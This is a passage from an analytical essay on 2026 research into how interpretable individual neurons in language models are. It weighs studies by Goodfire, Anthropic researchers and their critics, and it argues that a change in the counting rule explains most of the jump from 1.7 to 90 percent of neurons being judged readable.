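where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the layer's input, and $\sigma$ leaves large positive values of $g$ almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones. When $g$ is large,

$$a \approx g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right],$$

so the activation is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large and strongly negative when $g-u$ is large. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that these correspond to two nearly unrelated patterns in the input, and they therefore treat each neuron as two units.

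Counting each pole separately is sensible, but it makes neurons look more interpretable than they are. A neuron with one role on its positive side and another on its negative side counts as two clean poles, even though the neuron has two roles. If 90 percent of poles were clean and the two sides were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would be clean on both sides, and many of those would have two unrelated roles. GPT-2 XL's neurons barely go below zero, so counting this way would have raised the 2023 figure only slightly.

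### Describing a neuron by its role

On November 10, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical study. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) accept that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what the observer counts as a single concept. They therefore ask first what a neuron does in the network's computation, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

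For a given activation, the team traces which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They call this a subcircuit, and they group a neuron's similar subcircuits into modes. Two kinds of text that activate a neuron belong to one mode if the same earlier neurons drive it and the same later ones use it. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The team also says that some neurons are polysemantic.

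This makes the count depend less on whether an annotator sees a connection between two texts, though someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to belong together. A neuron with one mode could also still baffle readers, because the network might consistently use a combination of inputs that no person finds natural. That is a drawback for anyone who takes interpretability to be about readers.

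The study first tests how many activations the network needs. Its model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which part of each layer consists of many small subnetworks and a router sends each token to a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, its average penalty for poor predictions, by 2.9 percent. Weak activations therefore contribute little to predicting ordinary text, which is a good reason to care less about them.

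However, an average can hide serious failures. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise by an average of 0.058 per token. That could mean every prediction is slightly worse, or that the right word becomes 22,000 times less likely at one token in about 170 and nothing else changes. The test also doesn't measure whether the remaining activations are readable.

The second test is closer to the detection scores used for sparse autoencoders. Given a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. This rules out empty or wrong descriptions but, as with the "stop" feature, not ones that are too broad. A neuron that responds only to the Titanic could pass with the description "ships".

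The 95 percent figure would also be less impressive in a monitor for something rare. Suppose the figure applies equally to passages that activate a neuron and passages that don't, and that the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand. A monitor that checked 100,000 passages would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be correct.

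In the third test, a language model used the description to simulate the neuron's activations token by token, and the researchers put the simulated values into the network. Their result can be written as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where each $L$ is a measure of damage to the model: with the neuron removed, with the simulation in its place, and with the best restoration possible in the test. Recovery was 73 percent. Suppose that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.10 and that the best restoration brings this down to 0.02. Then the simulation brings it down to about 0.04, repairing 73 percent of the restorable damage but 58 percent of the total.

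This is the strongest of the three tests because a description will do badly if it fits the right texts but gets the strength of the neuron's response wrong. But it applies only to strong activations and doesn't test whether anyone understands what the neuron contributes to the output. A neuron that responds to a single common word could easily pass too.

A language model also used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That would be hard to do if the descriptions were based on coincidences in the original examples. But this result again concerns a neuron's strongest activations, where Tigges and colleagues themselves find that descriptions are most precise.

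### What a neuron adds to the output

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, approached neurons from the other end in work published on November 23. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron with activation $a$ adds

$$a\,\mathbf{w}$$

to the stream of numbers that later layers read, and $\mathbf{w}$ is the same list of numbers every time. The input determines how strongly the neuron pushes and in which of two opposite directions.

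One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and also when it is asked about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by the texts that activate it, but it has a single, easily described effect on the output. Saying that it represents one concept would still be an overstatement, since the two Johns share only a name.

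In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative would pass this test, because it never adds both together. Their figure therefore measures something narrower than the 2023 scores did, and it does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 rubric, which covered both inputs and effects, required more than either approach.

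Shone and Dunlap also tested two older objections to studying neurons. One was that networks represent concepts differently in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They found that making a model get a fact wrong does usually require changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

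*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines whether neurons are useful for safety. Neurons selected for the purpose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, which is a weak baseline, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours and steered models about as well as trained methods, which is impressive because they needed no extra training. These results are valuable in this dispute because they don't depend on what counts as one job for a neuron.

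### The objections

Critics mostly questioned how much one can conclude from readable neurons. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some people had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

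Potts's first complaint has lost some of its force, because the studies published since then contain a good deal of evidence. Hilton's has not. It sounds as if 0.01 percent and 90 percent can't both be right, but they are fractions of different things. Someone could have a good description of nearly every neuron and still not know how thousands of them together produce an answer. (Nobody has an agreed way to measure the share of a network's workings that people understand, so Hilton's number is at least as rough as Cammarata's.)

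A third study involving Goodfire researchers, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly work together. To explain part of a prediction, a group had to be both necessary and sufficient for it within the layers tested. A group explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, but only 3.3 percent had an explanation covering twelve or more layers. Some of the shortfall may come from the search method, so these figures are not an upper limit on what neurons can explain.

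One group consists of six neurons that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them barely affects this prediction, but removing several starts to disrupt it. Accurate descriptions of each neuron alone would not reveal that the neurons compensate for one another.

Others objected to the evidence for sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 percent. If all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent is enough to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9 percent.

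In the same post's tests of 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number per token grew from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger networks therefore look easier to read when researchers report the share, but harder when they report the number. The number seems more relevant for tracing a whole prediction, and the share for judging whether an individual neuron is selective.

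inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. The post leaves open whether this applies to the model Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the texts determine how hard interpretation is. People wanted to look inside networks to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations, but an explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. This strengthens the worry that a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the collection of texts, because the untested texts are the ones that matter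 most. The post suggests asking whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. None of the three headline figures from Tigges and colleagues measures this.

### Discovery or redefinition

Part of the rise comes from a discovery, some of it made before Cammarata's essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons can describe a model's computations with as few units as sparse autoencoders do.

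The most persuasive evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, because it doesn't rely on anyone's judgment of meaning. They studied transcoders, which are designed to replace neurons, and looked for units whose weights closely match those of a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, such units accounted for a large part of all activity in later layers, often about half. They were also the units that tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start. However, matching units were scarce in early layers, and transcoders captured specific two-word phrases that hardly any single neuron did.

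But most of the gap between 1.7 and 90 percent probably comes from the new counting rule. Better tools can't easily explain it, since people already liked many of the 2023 descriptions that scored badly. Two of the changes are well justified. The small rise in loss is a reason to give weak activations less weight, and the mathematics of gated neurons is a reason to count the two sides separately. In both cases researchers learned something about networks and adjusted the concept to fit, much as Chang describes for thermometers. The allowance for "related" offshoots has less support, because nobody has set a standard for relatedness that a neuron could clearly fail.

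A fair test would apply both counting rules to both models, using today's tools throughout. Researchers would fix the rules in advance, and the people applying them wouldn't know which network a unit came from. They would also need units that ought to do badly, such as random combinations of neurons, which Tigges and colleagues already use as a baseline. Networks with random weights would be another useful comparison, since Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of them. The results might look like these invented figures:

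| Units | Readable by the 2023 rule | Readable by the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, neurons | 25% | 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, random combinations | 5% | 40% |

In this scenario, better tools would have raised GPT-2 XL's figure from 1.7 to 10 percent under the old rule. Switching to the newer model would then add 15 points, and the new rule another 65. If the rule changed before the model, the rule would add 60 points and the model 20. In either order, the new rule would account for about two thirds of the rise or slightly more.

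The last row would help to show whether the new rule is useful. If 90 percent of random combinations also had one main job under this rule, it would be too lenient to provide evidence about neurons. In the invented results, the rule is lenient, but it separates neurons from random combinations by 50 percentage points, compared with 20 for the old rule. It would therefore be the better measure, even though it inflates the total.

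inneratom-ai plans a study in which people label neurons to check the 90 percent figure. That could show whether other people agree with Cammarata's audits, but it would need the older rule and the older model too in order to explain the rise. The texts should come from someone with no stake in the result and should include the unusual kinds that testingthewaters lists. Participants could then predict what happens on those texts when researchers switch a neuron off, with half of them seeing its description and the other half only the prompt.
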